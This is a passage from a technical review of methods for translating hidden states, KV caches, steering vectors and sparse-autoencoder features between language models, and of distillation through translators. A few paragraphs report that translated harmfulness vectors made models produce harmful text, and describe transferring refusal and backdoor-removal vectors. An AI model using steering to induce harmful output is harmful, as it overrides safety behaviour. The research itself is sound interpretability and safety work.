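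Deng and colleagues tested how much error a cache can tolerate by replacing a model's keys with the most similar ones it had produced in other contexts. The substitutes had a cosine similarity of 0.83 to the originals, but accuracy fell to zero, compared with 66.5 per cent with the model's own correct cache and 18 per cent with the answer blanked out of the passage. They concluded that a receiver should keep its own cache and get the sender's as well. A receiver that could attend to both caches did several times better than 18 per cent before any training. With a small trained adapter, it was as accurate as when it read the full passage itself.

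*Cache-to-Cache* (2025) also keeps the receiver's cache, but merges the two caches with a trained module called a fuser. As *Latent Cache Flow* (2026) explains, both models first process the prompt, and the method pairs up their layers. A small network then combines the sender's and receiver's keys and computes an update in the shape of the receiver's cache:

$$K' = K_{\text{receiver}} + \Delta K$$

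The fuser handles values the same way, and learned gates control the mixing. The receiver then generates its answer from the enriched cache. Because the update is residual, the fuser can leave the receiver's cache nearly unchanged wherever the sender provides no useful information.

*Cache-to-Cache* reports higher accuracy and better efficiency than exchanging text messages, across several tasks and combinations of models. But higher accuracy alone doesn't show that the sender's cache caused the improvement, since training the fuser might itself help the receiver. Deng and colleagues cite an audit by Zhang and Emu (2026), which found that agents can appear to communicate through such channels when little information passes between them. One way to check would be to feed the fuser a cache from an unrelated prompt.

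### Blending caches without training

Khare (2026), in *Think Before You Speak*, removed the fuser. Some models in the Qwen3 family have caches of the same shape, so Khare took a weighted average of two models' caches instead. The table gives accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions on which guessing scores about 25 per cent.

| Sender → receiver | Receiver alone | Sender alone | Best blend | Sender's cache only | Text hint |
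|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B → 4B | 78.0 | 85.0 | 86.6 | 71.4 | 83.8 |
| 4B → 8B | 85.0 | 78.0 | 86.0 | 54.6 | 87.8 |
| 1.7B → 0.6B | 53.6 | 65.4 | 54.6 | 24.6 | 52.4 |
| 0.6B → 1.7B | 65.4 | 53.6 | 66.2 | 25.0 | 61.6 |

Blending the 8B model's cache into the 4B model raised the 4B model's accuracy by 8.6 points, to slightly above the 8B model's. These results use the best of nine tested proportions, so small gains, such as the one point from blending the 4B model's cache into the 8B model, may partly reflect that selection. In that direction, a one-sentence hint in plain text worked better than blending.

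Surprisingly, the 4B model scored 71.4 per cent using the 8B model's cache without any translation. Fully separate training should leave the two models' coordinates unrelated, as it seems to have done for the 1.7B and 0.6B models, so the larger pair may share some training history.

The blend was also faster than the text hint. On ARC-Challenge, another science benchmark, the 4B model produced its first token after 0.12 seconds with the blend and 1.47 seconds when it waited for the hint. The time to a complete answer fell less, from 3.9 to 2.6 seconds. But both models still have to process the whole prompt, so averaging their answer probabilities would be a natural alternative to compare against.

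### A linear map for the whole cache

*Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families* (Heo, Shafipour and colleagues, 2026) presents a method developed at NVIDIA. It translates the sender's complete cache using ridge regression instead of a trained fuser, so the receiver doesn't have to process the prompt to compute its own cache.

The keys first need some preparation. These models mark a token's position by rotating its key through angles that depend on that position. The method undoes the sender's rotation, applies the fitted map and then applies the receiver's rotation:

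$$\hat K_{\text{receiver}} = \big(K_{\text{sender}}\,\Theta_{\text{sender}}^{-1}\,W + b\big)\,\Theta_{\text{receiver}}$$

Here $K_{\text{sender}}$ holds the sender's keys as rows, $W$ and $b$ are the fitted matrix and shift, and the two $\Theta$ matrices are the position rotations. A map fitted this way does not depend on a token's position, so it can also handle prompts longer than those used for fitting. Values carry no position rotation, so the method maps them directly.

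Every attention head in every layer of the receiver has its own map. Each map draws on several sender layers, chosen by how well they predict the receiver's layer. With Qwen3 14B as the sender and Qwen3 32B as the receiver, using one sender layer instead of eight reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 91.0 to 0.4 per cent.

Heo and colleagues fitted the maps on 500 passages of 1,024 tokens each and tested six pairs of networks, each pair from a single model family. Retention is the receiver's accuracy with the translated cache as a percentage of its accuracy with its own cache. The second column of figures adjusts for guessing, so a receiver that only guesses scores zero.

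| Sender → receiver | Average retention | Adjusted for guessing | GSM8K alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B → 32B | 97.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3 8B → 32B | 87.5% | 80.7% | 68.8% |
| Ministral 3B → 8B | 76.2% | 65.9% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B → 70B | 72.8% | 62.9% | 18.2% |
| Ministral 3B → 14B | 44.2% | 14.7% | 3.2% |
| Ministral 8B → 14B | 41.6% | 11.1% | 1.6% |

The first row shows that a receiver can work almost normally from a fully translated cache, so the rule that Deng and colleagues proposed does not always apply. Their substitute keys came from other contexts, whereas Heo and colleagues translated the key for the same token in the same passage. The two kinds of keys can have similar cosine scores despite this difference in content.

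Performance drops most on GSM8K in five of the six pairs. Most of the other benchmarks only require the receiver to rank a few possible answers, but solving an arithmetic problem takes many steps, and one misread number can make the solution wrong.

The two worst pairs failed because the linear map did not generalize to new text. On text from HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a passage, it predicted the keys much less accurately than guessing their average would have. Replacing the map with a small neural network fitted to the same data raised HellaSwag retention from 68.0 to 92.3 per cent for Ministral 3B to 14B, and from 58.7 to 95.5 per cent for 8B to 14B. The network did slightly worse than the linear map on two pairs for which the map already worked.

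How well a map fitted its own data was again a poor predictor of HellaSwag retention, with a correlation of −0.20 across the six pairs in both directions. Heo and colleagues found a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.57, by comparing the attention outputs that the receiver computed from the translated and original caches. An error in a key has no effect in a direction to which the receiver's queries are insensitive, while a much smaller error can have a large effect in a direction that they use heavily.

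Translating the cache for a prompt of about 32,000 tokens from Qwen3 14B to 32B took 0.28 seconds, while the 32B model took 6.98 seconds to read the prompt itself. The translator's matrices contain between 1.0 and 3.4 billion numbers, depending on the pair of models, which is more than some complete language models contain. Its success shows that the relation between the caches is largely linear, but a translator this large doesn't show that the relation is as simple as the single rotation in the France experiment.

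Moving a conversation to a larger model is worthwhile only if that model, working from the translated cache, does better than the smaller model would have done by continuing alone. Retention doesn't measure this either, because the larger model can retain most of its accuracy and still do no better if the smaller model was nearly as accurate to begin with.

*Latent Space Communication via K-V Cache Alignment* (2026) trains adapters that move each model's cache into and out of one shared space, so each pair of models doesn't need its own translator. Heo and colleagues tested only models whose keys and values had matching shapes, and they leave open whether a linear map could convert a cache from one model family to another, such as from Qwen3 to Llama 3.1.

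## Transferring concept directions and feature dictionaries

A steering vector represents a concept in general, so an experimenter can translate it once and add it to the receiver's states on any input, whereas a translated hidden state or cache is useful only for the input that produced it. A sparse autoencoder provides thousands of concept directions, often with a written label for each.

### Extracting, mapping and adding a direction

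To find a direction for happiness, an experimenter runs a language model on pairs of texts that differ in the concept, such as instructions to act happy and to act sad, and records the state at the last token of each. If $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ are the two states for pair $i$, the steering vector is usually their average difference:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(x_i^+ - x_i^-\right)$$

Some researchers use the first principal component of the differences instead.

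Translating a direction is simpler than translating a state. With a linear translator $T(x) = \bar y + W(x - \bar x)$, the averages cancel out of any difference:

$$T(x^+) - T(x^-) = W(x^+ - x^-)$$

The translated vector is therefore $Wv$, and the experimenter adds $\beta Wv$ to the receiver's states at a chosen layer while the receiver generates text. A small $\beta$ has little effect and a very large one produces nonsense, so researchers usually tune $\beta$ by hand.

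Suppose $W$ turns vectors 90 degrees anticlockwise and doubles them, as in the earlier three-point example. If the sender's average state is (3, 1) for happy texts and (1, 1) for sad ones, then $v$ is (2, 0) and $Wv$ is (0, 4). With $\beta = 0.5$, a receiver state of (5, 1) becomes (5, 3).

### One map for many concepts

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, using least-squares maps with eleven concepts and three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One of the concepts was corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction. The table gives the average probability that Llama 2 assigned to the corrigible one of two answers.

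| Vector added to Llama 2 | Probability of corrigible answer |
|---|---|
| none | 63.8% |
| Llama 2's own | 91.2% |
| Qwen2's, translated | 91.4% |
| Llama 3.1's, not translated | 56.0% |
| Qwen2's, multiplied by a random matrix | 47.2% |

The last two rows are close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so the translation clearly mattered. But the near-perfect match between Qwen2's vector and Llama 2's own is less informative than it looks, because Huang and colleagues fitted the map on the same contrasting texts that defined the concept. If the map reproduces the receiver's states $y_i^+$ and $y_i^-$ for all those texts, then

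$$Wv = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(Wx_i^+ - Wx_i^-\right) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(y_i^+ - y_i^-\right),$$

which is the receiver's own steering vector. Least squares normally fits every text exactly when there are fewer texts than dimensions. With more texts, the result still holds if a linear function of the sender's states can tell the two sides of each contrast apart. The experimenter could have computed the same vector from the receiver alone.

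A map fitted on texts about a different concept avoids this problem. Vectors translated this way raised the probability of the intended answer in 38 of 42 comparisons. On open-ended answers, a language model rated the text as expressing the concept more strongly in only 26 of 42. With these maps, harmfulness vectors made an average of 51 per cent of outputs harmful, compared with 94 per cent when the map was fitted on harmfulness texts and 4 per cent or less without steering. A single map can therefore serve several concepts, but its effects are weaker and less reliable. Across all the measures, 22 of the 108 comparisons in the paper's table were worse than no steering, although its text gives the figure as 17 of 216.

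The same study found that a vector from a small model could control a larger one. Qwen2-0.5B's harmfulness vector made that model produce harmful text at most 54 per cent of the time. When translated to Qwen2-7B, the vector made the larger model do so 86 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for the larger model's own vector. Here too the map was learned from texts about harmfulness, so the result may depend little on how the small model represents the concept.

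*PRISM* (2026) transfers directions from a smaller tool-calling model to a larger one in the same family. It fits a ridge map between the two models' main principal components using only benign inputs, so the map cannot simply reproduce the larger model's response to the contrast.

### Carrying safety interventions across

Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, used learned maps to transfer safety-related steering vectors between models, working with the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Some vectors were meant to make the receiver refuse harmful requests, and others to remove a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger in the prompt. Both kinds changed the receiver's outputs as intended, including when they came from a smaller model.

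They also proposed a harder task, called corrupted capabilities, in which fine-tuning gives a model useful knowledge tied to a backdoor. The intervention has to suppress the backdoor without losing the knowledge. A vector that merely disrupts the receiver can also stop a backdoor from working, so it would pass a test that only checks whether the backdoor is gone, but it would fail this one.

### The Master Key hypothesis

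Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) proposed in *The Master Key Hypothesis* that even a capability such as step-by-step reasoning corresponds to a direction in a small subspace, and that a linear map can transfer this direction to another model. Their method, UNLOCK, needs no labels or training. To get a direction for step-by-step reasoning, they ran the sender model on the same questions with two prompts, one for only the answer and one for the reasoning as well.

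The map is deliberately coarse. UNLOCK keeps the $k$ main directions of each model's states and fits a $k \times k$ matrix between them. At every layer it then adds the translated direction $v$ to the receiver's last-token state $h$ and restores the original length:

$$u = \frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert} + \alpha\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}, \qquad h' = \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert}$$

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K arithmetic problems. The last column uses the answer-only prompt, so any reasoning has to come from the added direction.

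| Receiver | Sender | Answer-only prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Answer-only prompt with direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 14B | 9.2 | 64.4 | 56.0 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 7B | 16.0 | 77.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1B | 10.0 | 53.8 | 63.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 13B | 10.0 | 53.8 | 36.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9B | 5.8 | 13.3 | 9.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2B | 3.0 | 66.6 | 60.1 |

The gains mostly match what the receiving model can already do when asked to reason. Gemma-2-2B gains little from a step-by-step prompt, and it gained little from the 9B model's direction. But the 2B model's direction raised the 9B model's score from 3.0 to 60.1 per cent. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that the method draws out abilities the receiving model acquired in pretraining, its initial training on large amounts of text, and cannot supply missing ones.

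In the main result for step-by-step reasoning, the 14B model's direction raised Qwen1.5-7B's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 8.0 to 20.1 per cent. A step-by-step prompt alone raised it to 17.9 per cent, so most of the gain was possible without the 14B model.

The sender contributed almost nothing when $k = 1$, because the map then turns every sender vector into a multiple of one direction, which comes entirely from the receiver's own states. After rescaling, the sender's vector determines only the sign of that direction at each layer. Three of the 24 best settings for step-by-step reasoning used $k = 1$, including one that raised Gemma-2-9B from 21.0 to 74.3 per cent on SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems. Adding random directions of the same length would show how much of the other gains depended on the sender.

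The best $k$ in the other settings ranged up to 1,024, which gives little support to the idea that the relevant subspace is small. High values could also have side effects. With $k$ at 256 or 512, Qwen1.5-14B sometimes answered English questions with step-by-step reasoning in Chinese.

A second set of experiments took the direction from the difference between a base model and its post-trained version, which was trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. This time, all models had step-by-step prompts. The direction from Qwen3-4B raised the base Qwen3-14B's score on AGIEval Math from 61.1 to 71.3 per cent, above the post-trained 14B model's 67.8 per cent. But the post-trained 4B model, which the method needs to extract the direction, scored 75.6 per cent by itself.

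The post-trained 14B model may also be a weak standard of comparison. Balasubramanian and colleagues cut off answers at 4,096 tokens and left out the chat formatting that post-trained models normally receive. The model scored 27.9 per cent on Minerva Math, another of the benchmarks, below its base model's 34.7 per cent.

Results for Gemma 3 were much weaker. The direction raised the base 12B model from 33.1 to at most 33.7 per cent on AGIEval Math, while its post-trained version scored 76.7. This fits the claim that the receiver must already have the ability, but a poor map between the Gemma models could also explain it. The evidence from Gemma-2-2B is clearer because prompting, which involves no map, hardly helped either.

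Where the method worked, the receiver's answers began with a narrower range of words, often a statement that it would solve the problem in steps. Balasubramanian and colleagues take this as a sign that the direction makes successful lines of reasoning more likely without adding new ones.

### Matching directions, failing dictionaries

Transferring a sparse autoencoder involves more than transferring its directions. Its encoder computes how active each feature is, and its decoder adds up the features' directions in proportion to their activity:

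$$f_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_j\cdot x + b_j), \qquad \hat x = c + \sum_j f_j\,d_j$$

Here $w_j$ is the direction the encoder reads for feature $j$, $d_j$ is the direction the decoder writes for it, and $b_j$ and $c$ are constant offsets. To compare two networks, researchers often train an autoencoder on each and, for each $d_j$ in one dictionary, look for the most similar decoder direction in the other.

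By this measure, the copies of Pythia-70m that McCann studied had learned almost the same features. In the intermediate layers, at least 99 per cent of features had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the best matches averaged 0.91 to 0.93. But without a rotation, one copy's autoencoder reconstructed another copy's states less accurately than guessing their average would.

Both results can be true because the comparison uses only the decoder's directions, while reconstruction also depends on the encoder. Suppose network A adds (1, 0) to its state when a text mentions a cat and (0, 10) when it mentions a car. Network B adds (0, 1) for a cat and (10, 0) for a car. Both dictionaries contain the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), so every feature has a match with a cosine similarity of 1, even though A's cat feature matches B's car feature.

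A's encoder, however, is tuned to the strengths that occur in A:

$$f_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - 1), \qquad f_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_2 - 10)$$

If a text mentions both a cat and a car, A's state is (1, 10). A's encoder returns 1 and 10, and the reconstruction is exact. B's state for the same text is (10, 1). A's encoder returns 19 and 0 for this state, so the reconstruction is (19, 0). Over the four combinations of cat and car, the squared errors add up to 164, compared with 101 for always predicting B's average state. The share of variation explained is therefore −0.62. Swapping B's two coordinates before encoding, and swapping them back after decoding, makes every reconstruction exact.

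For larger networks, the fitted rotation $R$ takes the place of the swap. If $S_A$ is A's whole autoencoder and the states are centred, the transferred version is

$$S_B(x) = R^\top S_A(Rx).$$

The example works only because swapping the axes happens to turn the dictionary into itself. A random rotation in 512 dimensions should instead leave each of the 4,096 features with a best match below 0.2, but McCann measured 0.9. The rotation explains why the encoder fails, but not why the decoder's directions match.

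The autoencoders may have started from the same random directions and barely moved during training. They had only about 65,000 tokens to learn from, which is very little for 4,096 features. The high cosines would then reflect the shared starting point and give no information about the networks. Repeating the comparison with different starting directions for each autoencoder would show whether this explanation is right.

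Other work gives reason to doubt the 99 per cent figure. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on a single layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. The dictionaries shared just 30 per cent of their features. EleutherAI analysed smaller dictionaries for Pythia-160m and found that they shared 53 per cent, counting features as a match only if both their encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7.

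Features that fail to match can still reflect structure that the networks share. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that features that recur between runs carry most of the information needed for reconstruction. The others have weak individual effects, but groups of them lie in subspaces that do recur. Two dictionaries can therefore represent the same subspace with different features, so a missing match does not prove that a network lacks the underlying information.

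### What a rotation recovers

Good reconstruction after a rotation is also weak evidence that two networks share features. In a small network that McCann trained to match brackets, random noise with the same average and pattern of variation as the real states scored 0.94 to 0.98 on reconstruction. The autoencoder can therefore do well on states that share only these statistics with the real ones.

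Comparing the activity of individual features is a stricter test. After rotation, 15 to 51 per cent of features, depending on the layer, had activity that correlated above 0.5 between two Pythia copies. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality* (2024) uses similar evidence to pair features that respond to the same inputs, then compares the two sets with measures that rotation does not affect.

Features that respond alike may still affect the output differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore recommends reporting how many matched pairs also pass a test of whether editing either feature has the same effect on the output. In the vision network DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

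Nobody has yet shown that these random-looking rotations also repair steering vectors. The abstract of McCann's paper claims that they do, but the paper's steering experiments used unrotated vectors. A companion post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, lists the improvement as a prediction.

Without rotation, the vectors changed the output of other Pythia copies 1.8 to 10 times as much as that of the copy they came from. McCann calls this inverted transfer. But the measure used, Kullback–Leibler divergence, gives only the size of a change in the output probabilities, not its direction, so it cannot show that the concept was reversed.

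Dictionaries can also go out of date within a single training run. Between an early and the final checkpoint of one Pythia copy, the share of variation explained was −0.86 without a rotation and 0.73 with one, though this is only one comparison at one layer.

An imperfect transferred dictionary can still be useful. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025, summarised by McCann) used affine maps to transfer autoencoder weights from smaller language models to larger ones. Using the transferred weights as a starting point for further training saved substantial computation.

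### One labelled atlas for many models

Labelling a dictionary takes a lot of work, because someone has to train the autoencoder, generate a description of each feature and check the descriptions. *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) does this for one model and transfers the labels to others. Its atlas is a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 automatically labelled features.

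To connect a new model, they run 500,000 passages of text through both models and record each coordinate's highest value in each passage. Using one value per passage avoids having to match tokens between models. They then fit a matrix $T$ with one row for each of the new model's coordinates and one column for each atlas feature. Like a Procrustes map, $T$ is not allowed to stretch anything, so its rows have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.

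A user who wants to find chess in the new model builds a query $q$ with a 1 for each chess-related atlas feature and a 0 for every other. The translated query is

$$s = T\,\frac{q}{\lVert q\rVert}.$$

The largest entries of $s$ identify the coordinates most closely associated with chess. In three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, this method found neurons that responded to commentary on chess games or to descriptions of chess software. The whole of $s$ can also serve as a steering vector.

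Puri and colleagues tested the search on 454 Llama neurons, using texts written to match each neuron's description. The search had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.97, where 1 means the right neuron always came first, compared with 0.03 for linear regression. All 454 neurons had passed a reliability check, so the test left out neurons with poor descriptions.

For steering, they measured how much of the possible increase in concept-related outputs each method achieved at its best strength. For example, going from 20 to 60 per cent of outputs would count as 50 per cent, because it is half of the possible increase from 20 to 100.

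| Model steered | Random direction | Linear regression | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.4% | 2.8% | 24.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 1.6% | 2.5% | 24.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 19 | 3.1% | 5.2% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, several layers | 1.6% | 7.2% | 85.1% |

This is stronger evidence of transfer than a map fitted on contrasting texts for the concept would provide, because the matrix came from general text and the receiver got no examples of the concept. However, the measure does not assess the quality of the generated text. In one example, a query for Reddit comments made Llama repeat that it wasn't sure it understood the joke.

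Puri and colleagues estimate that reusing the atlas cuts the compute needed to interpret a new model by a factor of ten to a hundred. The usual process typically runs through billions of tokens, while their whole collection, including the half they kept for testing, had just over 30 million. Procrustes did better than the alternatives with as few as 50,000 passages.

The transferred labels are only approximate. In another test, they ranked passages by a translated feature and checked whether those that activated the original atlas feature came first. Average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, was between 0.36 and 0.49, compared with 0.05 by chance. Keeping only one value per passage may contribute to the errors, because if doctors and hospitals nearly always appear in the same passages, the fit has little information to separate them.

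Relying on one atlas also means that a wrong label spreads to every model connected to it. A more serious risk for safety work is that the atlas contains only concepts found in Gemma 2 2B. If a larger model represents a form of deception that the atlas lacks, no one can find it by querying the atlas. Like other fitted maps, $T$ also produces an output, here a highest-scoring neuron, even for a concept that the new model lacks. Reading the passages that activate that neuron most strongly is an easy way to catch these false matches.

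## Teaching a student network a concept it lacks

A translated state or steering vector can affect a frozen receiver only through layers the receiver already has. Suppose a receiver's state has two coordinates, $z_1$ for how horse-like an animal looks and $z_2$ for nothing in particular. Its only output is a horse score of $3z_1 - 2$. A translator could write "has stripes" into $z_2$, but the score would not change. The receiver needs new weights for an output that uses both coordinates before it can name zebras. To recognise a zebra without the sender, it also needs new weights in earlier layers to detect stripes in the pixels.

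A receiver can sometimes use a concept it lacks without being trained. If it already represents horses and stripes, and its later layers respond sensibly to the combination, a translated "zebra" state may work. A language model can also use a new word that its prompt defines, but only while the definition remains in the prompt. In most other cases, someone has to train the receiver, which makes it a student.

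### Training through a translator

Ordinary distillation trains the student on the teacher's output probabilities. Hidden states contain more information, but the student cannot copy them directly because the coordinates differ and the student's layers are often narrower. Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014), in *FitNets*, therefore trained a translator together with the student. Let $t(x)$ be the teacher's state for input $x$ at a middle layer, $s(x)$ the student's state at its own middle layer, and $g$ the translator. The loss is

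$$L_{\text{hint}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert t(x) - g(s(x))\rVert^2 .$$

Training adjusts both $g$ and the student's weights up to the middle layer. Unlike the translators in earlier sections, $g$ maps the student's space to the teacher's. The experimenter discards $g$ afterwards, then trains the whole student on the correct labels and the teacher's output probabilities.

On handwritten digits, a student with about 30,000 weights had an error of 1.9 per cent when trained on labels alone and 0.65 per cent with ordinary distillation. Training it on the teacher's hidden states as well reduced the error to 0.51 per cent, a difference of 14 of the 10,000 test digits. The teacher, with 361,000 weights, had an error of 0.55 per cent. On CIFAR-10, a student with 2.5 million weights reached 91.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 90.2 per cent for its teacher, which had 9 million weights.

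Much of the benefit seems to have come from making deep networks easier to train. With a fixed computing budget, Romero and colleagues could not train students of more than 5 layers on labels alone or more than 7 with ordinary distillation, but they could train a 13-layer student using the teacher's hidden states. They point out that the two kinds of distillation differ only in the starting weights for the final training. The benefit of better starting weights does not show that the student acquired a particular concept from the teacher.

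Kim, Park and Kwak (2018), in *Paraphrasing Complex Network*, added a second module on the teacher's side. Their method, Factor Transfer, first trains a "paraphraser", much like an autoencoder, on the teacher's late hidden states. Its middle layer gives the teacher's factors $F_T$. The student and its translator then train together to produce matching factors $F_S$ while the student also learns to classify:

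$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \beta\left\lVert \frac{F_T}{\lVert F_T\rVert_2} - \frac{F_S}{\lVert F_S\rVert_2}\right\rVert_1$$

The weight $\beta$ sets how much the factors count. The table shows the error of a student with 0.6 million weights when Kim and colleagues removed either module.

| Training | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error |
|---|---|---|
| no teacher | 7.02% | 28.81% |
| paraphraser only | 6.18% | 27.61% |
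| translator only | 6.12% | 27.39% |
| both | 5.71% | 26.91% |
| teacher itself (2.2 million weights) | 4.96% | 24.10% |

Kim and colleagues reason that a student trained to reproduce the extracted information must have learned it well. But the student and the translator reproduce the factors together, and the finished student has to work without the translator, so it may not have learned all of the information itself.

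### When the translator absorbs the lesson

Suppose a student's state has two coordinates, $a$ and $b$, which are 1 when the left or right lamp in a picture is on and 0 otherwise. The teacher has a coordinate that is 1 when exactly one lamp is on. If all four combinations are equally common, the best linear translator with a constant offset always guesses 0.5. Its mean squared error is 0.25, which can fall only if the student changes. A translator with one hidden layer can compute

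$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a),$$

which is exactly the teacher's coordinate. The loss is then zero and nothing pushes the student to change. When the experimenter discards the translator, the concept goes with it.

Even a linear translator can learn part of what the student was meant to learn. If the teacher separates huskies from poodles by ±1 along some direction and the student by ±0.01, the translator can multiply the student's values by 100. This lowers the loss, but the student's later layers still receive only the ±0.01 difference.

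*VkD* (Miles, Elezi and Deng, 2024) restricts the translator to a matrix $P$ with $PP^\top = I$. Such a matrix preserves the dot product between any two student states, so the student itself has to adopt the teacher's arrangement of states. The paper reports relative improvements of up to 4.4 per cent over earlier methods on ImageNet.

*RAPID* (Swift and Psounis, 2026) uses a fixed translator, which cannot learn anything. It compresses the teacher's states to the student's width with a random matrix, which approximately preserves the distances between points if the student's space has enough dimensions. Swift and Psounis distilled a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model into one with 270 million parameters, and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model into one with 0.5 billion. The students' average scores on four benchmarks differed by at most 0.13 percentage points between random and trained translators.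 However, many individual scores were close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four answers, so it is hard to tell from these benchmarks which student had learned more. The two methods also weighted their losses differently.

According to *Understanding the Effects of Projectors in Knowledge Distillation* (2023), adding a trained translator improves distillation even when the teacher's and student's layers have the same width. This makes sense if the translator corrects for arbitrary differences in coordinates, since the student gains nothing by copying the teacher's coordinates. It is difficult to let the translator correct for these differences without also learning the concept in the student's place.

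A student's similarity to its teacher may also rise for reasons other than the matching loss. *CAFE* (2026) compares three losses for matching hidden states in a small speech recogniser. With all three, CKA between student and teacher rose from 0.49 to between 0.83 and 0.87. Two of the losses were versions of the method by Miles and colleagues. One pushed on the student about 200 times as strongly as the other, yet both led to similar CKA, which implies that learning the task had produced the alignment.

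Conversely, a student can learn from a teacher's outputs without adopting its hidden states. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that the two networks' features often stayed poorly aligned after distillation, even when both had started from the same weights. To find out what the teacher contributed, an experimenter therefore needs to test the student without the translator and compare it with a student trained on the same data without the teacher. Pont and Garth did this for FitNet and found that it made the teacher's concepts hardly any easier to read.

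### SemAlign

Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Neural Incompatibility*, avoid a trained translator altogether. Their method, SemAlign, transfers knowledge between language models of different sizes that share a vocabulary. A language model's last step multiplies its hidden state by an output matrix to give every token a score. The pseudo-inverse of that matrix gives each token a vector in the latent space. Since token $i$ has a vector $u_i$ in the teacher and $v_i$ in the student, the 32,000 tokens of the Llama 2 models can serve as anchors. SemAlign measures how similar a teacher state $h$ is to each token's vector, then adds up the student's vectors in the same proportions:

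$$\tilde h = \sum_i \cos(h, u_i)\, v_i$$

This resembles the relative representations of Moschella and colleagues, but with tokens in place of example inputs. The implementation keeps the token vectors at their original lengths, so it does not compute true cosines.

The 13-billion-parameter teacher has 40 layers and the 7-billion-parameter student has 32. SemAlign scores the teacher's layers by how much they matter for the task, keeps the 32 highest-scoring ones and pairs them with the student's layers in order. It then trains one student layer at a time, starting with the one nearest the input. The training uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weight matrices fixed and adds a small trainable correction to each.

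Each layer learns to match relations among tokens instead of a translated state. If the layer receives $x_i$ for token $i$ and outputs $y_i$, its own contribution is $y_i - x_i$, while the contribution that would reach the translated teacher state is $\tilde y_i - x_i$. After subtracting the average over all tokens and scaling each contribution to length 1, SemAlign computes the dot products between tokens, $K_{ij}$ for the student and $K^*_{ij}$ for the target. The layer's loss is

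$$L_{\text{rel}} = \frac{\sum_{i\neq j} |K^*_{ij}|\,(K_{ij}-K^*_{ij})^2}{\sum_{i\neq j}|K^*_{ij}|}$$

plus a term that penalises differences between the two models' output probabilities. Rotating all of a layer's centred contributions together would not change $L_{\text{rel}}$, so the output term has to make the layer write in directions that later layers can use. The version that Gu and colleagues (2026) published in *Findings of the ACL* describes a different layer loss, which compares token scores computed from the aligned states.

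The table shows the percentage of correct answers. HumanEval and MBPP are sets of programming tasks.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| student (7B) before training | 44.20 | 16.07 | 14.05 | 17.80 |
| student after SemAlign | 50.30 | 19.21 | 17.34 | 18.78 |
| teacher (13B) | 52.90 | 20.55 | 18.75 | 19.20 |

The student closed 70 per cent of the gap to its teacher on all four benchmarks, to within rounding. Tests this different would not normally agree so closely, and the results come from a single run, so they need repeating before anyone relies heavily on them. The comparison also lacks a student trained with the output term alone, as in ordinary distillation, so it doesn't show what the hidden states added.

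Teachers with much more specialised knowledge passed on a smaller share of it. CodeLlama-13B-Python, which had extra training on code, solved 47.56 per cent of HumanEval, but its student solved only 20.12 per cent. WizardCoder-13B-Python solved 56.71 per cent and its student 19.46 per cent. Across both programming benchmarks, the students closed 13 to 23 per cent of the gap to their teachers. Gu and colleagues suggest that a short transfer cannot reconstruct the extensive training behind such a teacher. The student could solve some programming tasks before the transfer, so its gains do not show that it acquired a concept it had lacked.

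### Knowledge packets

Sorte (2025), in *Model-to-Model Knowledge Transmission (M2KT)*, proposes sending concepts from one model to another without training examples. The teacher would export a "knowledge packet" that contains concept vectors, attention patterns, reasoning traces, information about its origin and a digital signature. A small translator $\phi$ in the student would map the concept vectors into the student's space. The main loss is

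$$L_{\text{geo}} = \sum_k \lVert \phi(c_k) - c_k^S\rVert^2$$

where $c_k$ is the teacher's vector for concept $k$ and $c_k^S$ is the student's own vector for it, obtained by probing the student.

The formula therefore assumes that the student already has the concept. If it does not, there is no correct $c_k^S$ to aim for. The step-by-step procedure also updates only $\phi$ and leaves the rest of the student unchanged. This fits a translator, but the proposal does not explain how that would give the student a new ability.

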